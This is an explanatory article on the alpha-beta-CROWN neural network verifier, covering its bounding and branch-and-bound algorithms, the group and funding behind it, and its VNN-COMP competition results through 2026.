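# Huan Zhang's group at Illinois and the alpha-beta-CROWN neural network verifier

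## The verification problem and the group behind the tool

Alpha-beta-CROWN, often written α,β-CROWN, is an open-source neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematical statements about neural networks. A user supplies a trained network, a region of possible inputs, and a property that the network's outputs must satisfy for every input in that region. The program searches for a proof that the property holds and for a counterexample, an input in the region for which it fails. Huan Zhang, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), leads its development. The verifier has won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2026.

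The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs and look at the outputs. Each run checks only one input, and a region contains infinitely many. Suppose a network takes a single number between 0 and 1, and only a positive output is safe. The output is 1 except between 0.53 and 0.57, where it dips, reaching −1 at 0.55. Tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 all give 1. A finer grid would soon find the dip in this one-input network, but the same approach is impractical for images. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and testing every combination of just the darkest and lightest permitted pixel values would take 2^784 runs, a number with 237 digits. Those tests would still miss any failure that occurs only between the extremes.

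Such failures occur in practice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, starts from the observation that slight changes to an input can make a network respond wrongly. A proof over the whole region rules out such failures there, and a developer can obtain it before the network goes into use. In *Community Perspective*, a Schmidt Sciences interview, Zhang gives the example of a carmaker that would run the verifier at the company before production, not inside the car.

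### The formal statement

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from Zhang's group, put the task in one line:

$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{B}.$$

The input x is a list of n numbers, and the region B is a box, meaning that each input $x_i$ may take any value between a lower limit $\ell_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, independently of the others. The function F is usually the network followed by a little arithmetic that expresses the property. In the example above, F is the network itself, B is the interval from 0 to 1, and the dip makes the statement false.

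Local robustness, the property that researchers have studied most, fits this form after one step of translation. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Take an image $x^0$ that the network correctly classifies as a 7, and allow every pixel to change by at most ε, so that B contains all images with $x^0_i - \varepsilon \le x_i \le x^0_i + \varepsilon$. Write $f_7(x)$ for the score of the correct class and $f_1(x)$ for the score of a rival. The margin between them is

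$$F_1(x) = f_7(x) - f_1(x).$$

If $F_1$ stays positive over the whole box, no permitted change to the image can make the network score 1 higher than 7. There is one such margin for each of the other nine digits, and the classifier is locally robust at this image if all nine stay positive. The result covers only this image and this ε. A different photograph of a 7 needs its own proof, which is why robustness benchmarks contain many images.

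Other properties cover regions that aren't tied to a particular example. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in data on the aircraft's own course and on a nearby intruder, and output advice such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. One property requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away. The box for this property spans every distance beyond some threshold, and ranges of speeds and headings.

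B must be a box, but the verifier can still be used for regions of other shapes. For a region such as a disc, Li and colleagues draw a box around it and prove the weaker condition that every x in the box either lies outside the disc or satisfies the property. The verifier accepts conditions joined by "and" and "or", so a user can build fairly elaborate specifications from inequalities of the form F(x) > 0.

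### Proved, refuted or unknown

Alpha-beta-CROWN returns "verified" if it proves the property, "falsified" with a counterexample if it finds one, and "unknown" if it does neither, typically because it reached the time limit. An unknown result doesn't indicate whether the network is safe, and a longer run or a better verifier might settle the question either way.

A user can check a counterexample without trusting the verifier by feeding the input to the network and looking at the output. A proof can't be checked this way, so the user has to rely on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier settles every case, with a proof or a counterexample, if given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. They compute a guaranteed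 lower limit on F that may be well below the true minimum, so a positive limit proves the property and a negative one leaves the question open. In *Beta-CROWN*, one of the papers behind the tool, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a complete verifier around a fast incomplete method of this kind.

A verification algorithm that is sound on paper may not be sound on a computer, because many such algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers' report on the latest contest, that an input very close to the boundary of a property can therefore be a counterexample or harmless depending on the software that runs the network. They fixed one reference version of that software for the contest, which makes the verdicts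 reproducible but does not remove the ambiguity.

### Why exact verification is hard

Verification is difficult because networks contain nonlinear functions. The most common is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and passes it through this function. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and the difficulty is not knowing which side the weighted sum falls on.

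Three ReLU neurons are enough to build the dip from the earlier example:

$$F(x) = 1 - 100\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.53) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.55) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.57)\big].$$

If the region runs only from 0 to 0.5, the input to every neuron is negative, so all three neurons output zero, F equals 1 throughout, and the proof is immediate. Over the full interval from 0 to 1, the input to the first neuron ranges from −0.53 to 0.47, so the neuron may be on or off depending on x. Researchers call such a neuron unstable. All three neurons are unstable here, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable combinations of on and off. For any one combination, F is a straight line, so its lowest point is at an end of the stretch where that combination applies. On the stretch from 0.53 to 0.55, F falls from 1 to −1, so x = 0.55 is a counterexample.

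This enumeration always works for a ReLU network, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues found that verifiers that split the problem this naively could handle only very small networks. But far fewer cases may matter in practice. In the three-neuron example, only four of the eight combinations can occur, because the neurons switch on one after another as x grows. Reluplex could skip many neurons during its search, which cut the number of cases by a factor of ten or more and let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

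Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no refinement is likely to remove the difficulty in every instance. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method that could always quickly determine whether one exists would also give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. These include many scheduling and logic puzzles for which decades of work have produced no efficient solution. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The figure 2^n is the number of combinations in an exhaustive search, and it is not a proven minimum for every algorithm.

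Alpha-beta-CROWN has the same worst case. According to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, the method is complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, but complete verification can add a lot of time and memory. With a finite time limit, the verifier can still return "unknown" for these networks.

### Two programs: auto_LiRPA and alpha-beta-CROWN

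The group distributes two pieces of software that are easy to confuse. The first, auto_LiRPA, is a library that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, given limits on its inputs. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". A linear relaxation is a pair of linear functions that enclose a nonlinear one from below and above, and the library combines such pairs across the network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the library. At the time, most methods of this type covered only simple layered networks, and researchers had to derive the formulas by hand for each new architecture. With auto_LiRPA, a user writes the network as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and the library derives the limits automatically, much as PyTorch derives gradients.

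Alpha-beta-CROWN is the full verifier built on top of auto_LiRPA. Suppose auto_LiRPA computes that the margin between 7 and 1 lies between −0.2 and 4. Both limits are correct, but the true minimum could be on either side of zero, and auto_LiRPA does not resolve which. Alpha-beta-CROWN takes the property as well as the network and tries to settle the question. Li and colleagues describe the sequence it follows for typical control problems. It first searches for a counterexample, then calls auto_LiRPA for a single round of bounds. If these are inconclusive, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each again (branch-and-bound), while making further searches for counterexamples.

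The library is also useful on its own. For example, an engineer with no property to prove can use the limits to work out which states a robot can reach in the next time step. The limits are also differentiable, so a training procedure can adjust a network to make them tighter. The library has a permissive BSD licence. The verifier is also open-source, but Ladner and colleagues note that some competition benchmarks require a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

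### The team and its funding

The verifier is older than Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). Zhang received a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2020, under Cho-Jui Hsieh, and was a postdoctoral researcher with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University from January 2021 to July 2023. Zhang joined UIUC in August 2023, according to the university's faculty page *Huan Zhang*. CROWN, the bounding method the verifier is named after, dates from 2018, when Zhang was still a doctoral student. Work on the verifier began in 2020, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*.

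Nine people from four universities appear on the winners' certificate from VNN-COMP (2021): Zhang and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Kaidi Xu and Xue Lin at Northeastern, Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana at Columbia, and Zhouxing Shi, Yihan Wang and Hsieh at UCLA. Several of them are also main authors on the papers whose algorithms the tool combines. The centre of the work has since moved to Illinois. For the 2026 competition, Xiangru Zhong led the team as a student, with Zhang as faculty adviser and seven other members, all from UIUC. Five more people worked on the verifier that year, but not directly on the competition benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues still list UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen alongside UIUC as organisations behind the tool, which fits its longer history of contributors.

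Public and philanthropic money has paid for much of this work. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, chose Zhang as an AI2050 Early Career Fellow in 2022. The fellowship provided $300,000 for research in 2023 and 2024, according to Zhang's homepage, *Huan Zhang (UIUC)*. The project started only after Zhang moved to Illinois. A newer grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs from August 2026 to July 2031 and is estimated to total $597,023, according to the NSF's *CAREER* award record. It funds work to extend the techniques beyond neural networks to general solvers, which determine whether any assignment of values satisfies a mixture of equations and logical rules.

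The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence also supported Zhang during the 2021 work on beta-CROWN. The *auto_LiRPA* library's documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists the Toyota Research Institute and MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, among the current sponsors.

Since the R2026a release, MathWorks has also offered a MATLAB add-on that runs alpha-beta-CROWN on networks in PyTorch or in ONNX, a common exchange format. The company's worked example checks an ACAS Xu network against the property about distant intruders, and the result agrees with that of a separate MathWorks example that verifies the same property. This is good evidence that people outside the group can run the tool, though MathWorks is not a wholly independent adopter because it gave Zhang a research award in 2025.

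## How the verifier computes bounds and splits cases

Each part of the name alpha-beta-CROWN refers to a step in the algorithm. CROWN computes guaranteed limits on a network's output. Alpha stands for adjustable slopes that tighten those limits, and beta for multipliers that the verifier needs once it splits a problem into cases. A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show all of them at work:

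$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The verifier must prove that f(x) + 0.6 is positive. This network is small enough to check by sketching its graph. The function is 0 up to x = −0.5, falls to −0.5 at x = 0, and rises to 0.5 at x = 1. The property therefore holds with 0.1 to spare, and the verifier needs a lower bound on f above −0.6.

### CROWN: a pair of lines around each neuron

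The crudest method uses only the range of each neuron's output. The first neuron outputs at least 0 and the second at most 1.5, so f is at least 2 × 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. This bound is correct but loose, because the second neuron outputs 1.5 only at x = 1, where the first outputs 1 rather than 0.

CROWN recovers some of this loss by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the method. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between ℓ and u. If z can't change sign, the neuron is stable and needs no approximation. If ℓ is below 0 and u above 0, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

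$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(z-\ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

A lower limit on f needs the lower line for a neuron with a positive weight and the upper line for a neuron with a negative one. The first neuron in the example has weight 2, so it contributes at least 2αx. The second has weight −1 and an input between −0.5 and 1.5, so its upper line is 0.75x + 0.75. Together they give

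$$f(x) \;\ge\; 2\alpha x - (0.75x + 0.75) \;=\; (2\alpha - 0.75)\,x - 0.75.$$

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its lowest point is at x = −1 or x = 1. The limit is −1.5 with α = 0 and −2 with α = 1, and neither is good enough.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this substitution from the output back to the input. At each ReLU layer, it replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's current coefficient. At each weighted sum, it multiplies the coefficients through. This produces a single linear function of the inputs that lies below the output everywhere in the box. Its minimum is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

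The lines depend on ℓ and u, so the method first needs a range for every hidden neuron. It treats each neuron as if it were the output and runs the same procedure on the part of the network before it. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows in proportion to m²n³, which is far less than an exhaustive search through combinations of neurons being on or off would require. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could compute bounds for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

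CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. With this rule, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee robustness to perturbations up to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that keeps the two lines parallel. But the rule sets α for each neuron separately, and minimising the area at each one doesn't always give the tightest bound on the output. In the example, the rule sets α to 1 and gives a bound of −2, whereas Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 would give −1.

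### auto_LiRPA: the same procedure on any graph

The auto_LiRPA library extends CROWN to any computation graph, a diagram in which each node is an elementary operation and each edge carries a result to the next operation. The library starts at the output node with a coefficient of 1 and processes each node only after all the nodes that use its result. At each node, it replaces the operation with its linear relaxation and passes the coefficients to the node's inputs. If two later operations use the same value, the library adds the coefficients from both, as in the example, where x receives 2α from the first neuron and −0.75 from the second.

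In the paper that introduced the library, Xu and colleagues proved that the final bounds are valid whenever each local relaxation is. To support a new operation, a developer therefore only has to supply valid linear bounds for that operation. For a stretch of a sine curve that bends one way, a chord on one side and a tangent on the other will do. For a product xy, with $\ell_x$ and $\ell_y$ the lower limits of x and y, the expression $(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y)$ can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives

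$$xy \;\ge\; \ell_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x \ell_y,$$

which is linear in x and y. Once the ranges are known, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues. The verifier can therefore afford to repeat it many times.

### Alpha-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can search for the best one without risking a false proof. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, did this by gradient ascent, the method of repeatedly nudging a parameter in the direction that increases a quantity. In the example, the lower limit on f as a function of α is

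$$-0.75 - |2\alpha - 0.75|.$$

As the slope α increases from 0, the limit rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in α, until it peaks at −0.75 when α = 0.375. The search can stop early because an imperfect slope still gives a valid limit, only a looser one.

The traditional way to get such a limit was linear programming, which finds the exact minimum of a linear function under linear constraints. A linear program can use both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, together with the upper line. In the example, it would also return −0.75. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the second neuron to output 0.75, although its true output is 0.5, and no choice of α removes that error.

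For fixed ranges of the hidden neurons, the best slopes always give the same bound as the linear program. In deeper networks, alpha-CROWN can get a tighter bound because it can also tune the slopes used to compute those ranges. This can narrow the ranges and bring the upper lines closer to the ReLUs, whereas the linear program takes the ranges as given.

### Splitting on a sign

The limit of −0.75 doesn't settle the question, so the verifier moves on to branch-and-bound. It picks an unstable neuron and considers the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off.

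Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron, whose input is x itself. If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x, and the second neuron's input, x + 0.5, ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so the second neuron is always on. Then f(x) is exactly x − 0.5. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and x + 0.5 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The second neuron is still unstable, but its upper line drops to 0.5x + 0.5, so f(x) is at least −0.5x − 0.5.

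With only one input, the verifier could now shrink the interval to [0, 1] or [−1, 0]. This rarely works in a real network, because a neuron's input usually mixes many of the network's inputs, so the inputs that turn it on don't form a box. Plain bound propagation can minimise only over a box, so it has to ignore the sign condition at this last step. Minimising both lines over the original interval from −1 to 1 gives −1.5 in the first case and −1 in the second, both worse than the −0.75 obtained before the split. Further splitting can't improve the first case, because it has no unstable neurons left. This is why Xu and colleagues, in *Fast and Complete*, still needed a linear-programming solver as a backup to make their verifier complete.

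### Beta-CROWN: enforcing the sign with multipliers

Beta-CROWN builds the sign condition into the function that the verifier minimises. Take the case where x is at least 0, and let β be any number that is at least 0. Then βx is never negative, so subtracting it from f(x) can only lower the value:

$$f(x) \;\ge\; f(x) - \beta x \qquad \text{for all } x \ge 0.$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over the entire box is therefore a valid lower bound for this case. For inputs that break the sign condition, βx is negative, so subtracting it raises the function where the verifier was finding its false minimum. In the other case, where x is at most 0, the verifier adds βx instead. The coefficient β is a Lagrange multiplier.

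| Case | Line after the split | Limit if the sign is ignored | Best β | Line with β | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x − 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x ≤ 0 | −0.5x − 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both cases now have a lower bound of −0.5, so f(x) + 0.6 is at least 0.1 on the whole interval, which completes the proof.

Each split neuron gets its own multiplier, and the verifier adds the corresponding term when the backward pass reaches that neuron. It tunes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed ranges, the best slopes and multipliers give the same limit as a linear program that includes every sign condition. They also proved that the method is complete for ReLU networks when the verifier keeps splitting.

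Completeness depends on recognising impossible cases. Suppose the verifier saves time by keeping the original range of x + 0.5, from −0.5 to 1.5, after the first split. Both cases then stay at −0.75, even with the best multipliers, and the verifier has to split the second neuron as well. One of the four resulting cases requires x to be at least 0 and x + 0.5 to be at most 0. No input satisfies both. In this empty case f(x) reduces to 2x, so a verifier that ignores the signs gets a limit of −2 and can never close it. With multipliers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the two conditions, the function to minimise is

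$$2x - \beta_1 x + \beta_2 (x + 0.5).$$

Setting $\beta_1 = 2 + \beta_2$ leaves a lower bound of $0.5\beta_2$, which grows without limit as $\beta_2$ grows. Only an empty case can have an arbitrarily high lower bound, so the verifier discards this case. The other three cases have lower bounds of −0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the proof again succeeds.

These steps are mostly multiplications of large arrays, which suit a GPU, a processor that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run this way. Li and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once. If the network has only a few inputs, the verifier often splits the input box instead of splitting neurons. A common rule is to multiply each input's width by its coefficient in the current linear bound and split along the input with the largest product, because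 that input contributes most to the uncertainty.

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues tested this trade of precision for speed on 100 robustness properties of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per property. BaBSR, a verifier that solved a linear program for every case, averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36 properties. Beta-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6 when it used BaBSR's rule for choosing which neurons to split. With a newer rule, which computes trial bounds for the most promising candidates, it averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3.

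Part of this gain came from hardware, since BaBSR ran on CPUs. The verifier from *Fast and Complete* already used a GPU but ignored the sign conditions when computing bounds. It averaged 695 seconds with 17 timeouts, so the multipliers probably also made a large difference.

### Cutting planes: linking neurons to each other

Even perfectly tuned slopes leave a gap, because each pair of lines describes one neuron in isolation. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality, often relating several neurons, that excludes impossible combinations of values. In the example, raising the input of a ReLU by 0.5 can raise its output by at most 0.5, so

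$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5.$$

Substituting this into f gives f(x) ≥ ReLU(x) − 0.5 ≥ −0.5. A single cut thus proves the property without any splitting.

GCP-CROWN (2022) lets bound propagation include such inequalities, again through multipliers. The cuts can come from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general-purpose program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. BICCOS (2024) instead derives cuts from the verifier's own search. Suppose the search has proved the property for all inputs that turn on both neurons 3 and 8. Any counterexample must then leave at least one of them off, and the verifier can use this as a cut in every other branch. BICCOS also tries to drop neurons from the condition, since a shorter condition rules out more cases.

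The cuts help more on some networks than on others. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, compared the methods on several image classifiers. On one MNIST network, beta-CROWN proved robustness for 71.0% of the test images, GCP-CROWN with solver-generated cuts for 71.5%, and BICCOS for 76.0%. The maximum possible was 76.5%, because the network misclassified the other images or attacks had found counterexamples. On a CIFAR-10 network, the solver's cuts raised the share proved robust from 42.0% to 47.5%, and BICCOS reached 48.0%. The average time per proved image rose from 4 seconds to about 10 with the solver's cuts and 9 with BICCOS.

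### GenBaB: splitting functions other than ReLU

Zero is the obvious place to split a ReLU, because the function is linear on either side. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends branch-and-bound to functions that have no such point, including sine, the sigmoid and multiplication. It chooses split points from a table computed in advance and uses the existing linear bounds to estimate which split would help most.

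The square function shows why this works. Between −1 and 1, the tightest parallel lines around x² are y = 0 and y = 1, which are 1 apart. Between 0 and 1, they are y = x − 0.25 and y = x, with a vertical gap of only 0.25. Halving the range therefore cuts the gap to a quarter. Further splits keep shrinking the gap but never close it, whereas one split closes it for a ReLU, so the completeness proof for ReLU networks does not carry over.

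The team's own description of the verifier, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), lists GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and GenBaB among its components. For smaller networks, the verifier also passes its tight bounds to a mixed-integer programming solver, which completes the verification.

### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the remaining cases

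The worked example needed four cases rather than two when the verifier kept its original ranges. Keeping them is normal in practice, because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs and recomputing every hidden neuron's range after each split would take too long. Zhou and colleagues note that existing implementations therefore computed the ranges once at the start and then tightened only the final bound.

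Clip-and-Verify makes some of these updates affordable by reusing linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. Return to the first attempt in the example, with α = 0. It failed because the overall limit on f was −1.5, but it also produced the inequality

$$f(x) + 0.6 \;\ge\; -0.75x - 0.15.$$

The right-hand side is positive for every x below −0.2, so the property already holds there and the verifier can clip the interval to [−0.2, 1]. On this smaller interval, x + 0.5 is always positive, so the second neuron is stable. A slope of 0.5 for the first neuron then gives a limit of −0.5, which proves the property without a split. The better limit of −0.75 comes from a flat line that doesn't prove the property for any x, so the verifier could not have used it to clip the interval.

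The verifier can also use sign conditions from earlier splits to clip a case. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and a split requires their sum to be at least 1. Neither input can then be negative, so the method's faster version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the range 0 to 1 for each input and re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over it. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

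The smaller square still contains points that break the condition, such as (0, 0). Complete clipping considers only the points in the square that meet the condition, which raises the lower bound on the sum of the inputs from 0 to 1. The calculation again uses multipliers, and for a single condition it finds the exact optimum by sorting a list of candidate values. Zhou and colleagues found that it ran at more than 880 times the speed of the commercial solver Gurobi, with similar accuracy. It is still too slow to use on every neuron in a large network, so the verifier applies it only to the neurons that seem to matter most.

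On a competition benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases alpha-beta-CROWN had to check from 142.3 million to 5.3 million. The verifier proved all 40 properties both with and without clipping. The total time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each case took longer. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping was fastest there, at about 1,200 seconds.

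### Where the method stalls

Relaxations become looser with depth. The gap between an unstable ReLU and its upper line is largest at zero, where it equals −ℓu/(u − ℓ). For a range from −1 to 1 the gap is 0.5, and for a range from −10 to 10 it is 5. An overestimated range in one layer therefore leads to looser lines, which widen the ranges in the next layer. By the last layer, the computed limit may be so far below the true minimum that a few splits hardly change it. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier left 13.5% of the images undecided for one CIFAR-10 network, even with clipping and cuts combined. It proved robustness for 51.5%, and the other 35% were misclassified or successfully attacked.

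More splitting would eventually settle these images, but each further level can double the number of cases, and thirty levels can produce more than a billion. Zhou and colleagues had to handle that many in a proof about a simulated drone's controller. The verifier reached no answer in three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 22 hours, after working through 1.1 billion cases.

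## What the competition results show

The 22-hour proof about the drone controller would have scored no points at VNN-COMP. The organisers normally cap the combined time limits for a benchmark at six hours, and a benchmark can contain hundreds of problems. The results are therefore good evidence of how much a verifier can settle quickly, but weaker evidence of whether each proof is correct.

### Rules and scoring

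The organisers run every verifier on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Each team picks a machine type, and most choose one with a GPU. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, has 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes each.

A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It earns nothing if it returns "unknown" or runs out of time, and there is no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, and add them up.

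On a 2026 benchmark with 60 instances, one error put alpha-beta-CROWN behind a rival that solved fewer instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one incorrectly, for 590 − 150 = 440 points. The rival, Vibecheck, solved only 53 but made no errors, for 530 points. Scores are percentages of the highest point total, so Vibecheck scored 100 and alpha-beta-CROWN scored 83 (440/530).

Scaling also gives small benchmarks a lot of influence. The smallest in the main contest has 12 instances, so each instance is worth more than 8 points of the final score, while each of the 1,080 instances in the largest is worth less than 0.1 points.

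### A narrow win in 2026

In 2025, the fifth of its six straight wins, alpha-beta-CROWN finished ahead of NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026, the closest rival was Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances:

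| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Results counted incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, which was 56 more than Vibecheck. In the extended track, which had six further benchmarks, it scored the maximum of 600.0 against Vibecheck's 574.0. Almost all of that gap came from one new benchmark based on ACAS Xu networks, where alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 50 instances and Vibecheck settled 38.

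Alpha-beta-CROWN's lead of 65.4 points over Vibecheck in the regular track is not very robust. More than half of it, 38.9 points, came from a traffic-sign recognition benchmark where neither verifier proved anything, but alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples to Vibecheck's 22. The lead would have been about 27 points larger without alpha-beta-CROWN's single incorrect result. The two tied for the top score on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. They settled every instance on ten of those, which are now too easy to separate the best verifiers.

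Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both also work on an older verifier, nnenum, which scored only 489.3 in the same contest. Experienced developers with an AI coding tool can now quickly build a verifier that almost matches alpha-beta-CROWN on these benchmarks, so rivals probably wouldn't need years of engineering to erode its lead.

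This is weaker evidence about the value of the underlying research, because Vibecheck tunes the slopes of its linear relaxations in the style of alpha-CROWN. It combines this with other known techniques and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as possibly new. It's also unclear how well Vibecheck would do on unfamiliar problems, since most of the benchmarks date from earlier contests.

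### What the full verifier adds

Comparing alpha-beta-CROWN with SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much it gains from branch-and-bound. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a minimal baseline. It first uses a gradient-based attack to search for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with auto_LiRPA's CROWN and alpha-CROWN bounds. If the bounds are inconclusive, it stops without trying branch-and-bound.

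It found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The full verifier therefore helps mostly with proving properties, as one would expect if many counterexamples are easy to find.

The comparison probably exaggerates that benefit. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, and three of the benchmarks exclude, by design, instances that simple bounds can prove. Without those three, SuperSimple's share of the proofs rises to 34%. Alpha-beta-CROWN's extra techniques made almost no difference on a malware-classification benchmark, where it proved 121 properties and SuperSimple proved 120.

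### Home advantage and tuning

The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with collaborators at Northeastern University. These seven didn't decide the 2026 result, although a team could easily favour problems that suit its own methods, even without meaning to. Alpha-beta-CROWN scored 643.9 on the seven and Vibecheck scored 646.1, so removing them would have slightly increased alpha-beta-CROWN's lead.

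Participants also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark with votes from at least half of the participants enters the regular track, and any other benchmark with at least one vote enters the extended track. A single team therefore can't remove a difficult benchmark, although a group of teams could keep it out of the main ranking. In 2026, every proposed benchmark received at least one vote.

The organisers also have a stake in the results. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors worked on competing verifiers, and none belonged to that year's alpha-beta-CROWN team. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can recompute the scores.

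Tuning is harder to rule out. Teams supply the settings for their own verifiers, and many networks return year after year. In 2025, teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test sets. This stopped them from fitting their verifiers to individual test instances, but they could still choose the settings that worked best on a familiar network. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning, so its lower score may partly reflect less preparation. Someone with a new network shouldn't expect alpha-beta-CROWN to settle 94% of their problems with the default settings. The organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future contests.

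One benchmark may have put the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, at a disadvantage. Kaulen chose the benchmark's 60 instances according to how long alpha-beta-CROWN had taken on them, and included 18 that it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN still came first, settling 38 instances to Vibecheck's 33.

### Can a "proved" verdict be wrong?

The organisers can't check a proof directly. If one verifier claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and reject the proof if the counterexample is valid. If nobody finds a counterexample, the verifier gets points for its proof whether or not the proof is correct.

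In 2023, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of small vision transformers, and no other verifier could refute them. The organisers later found the results unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, also reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark and received the full 100 points, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier.

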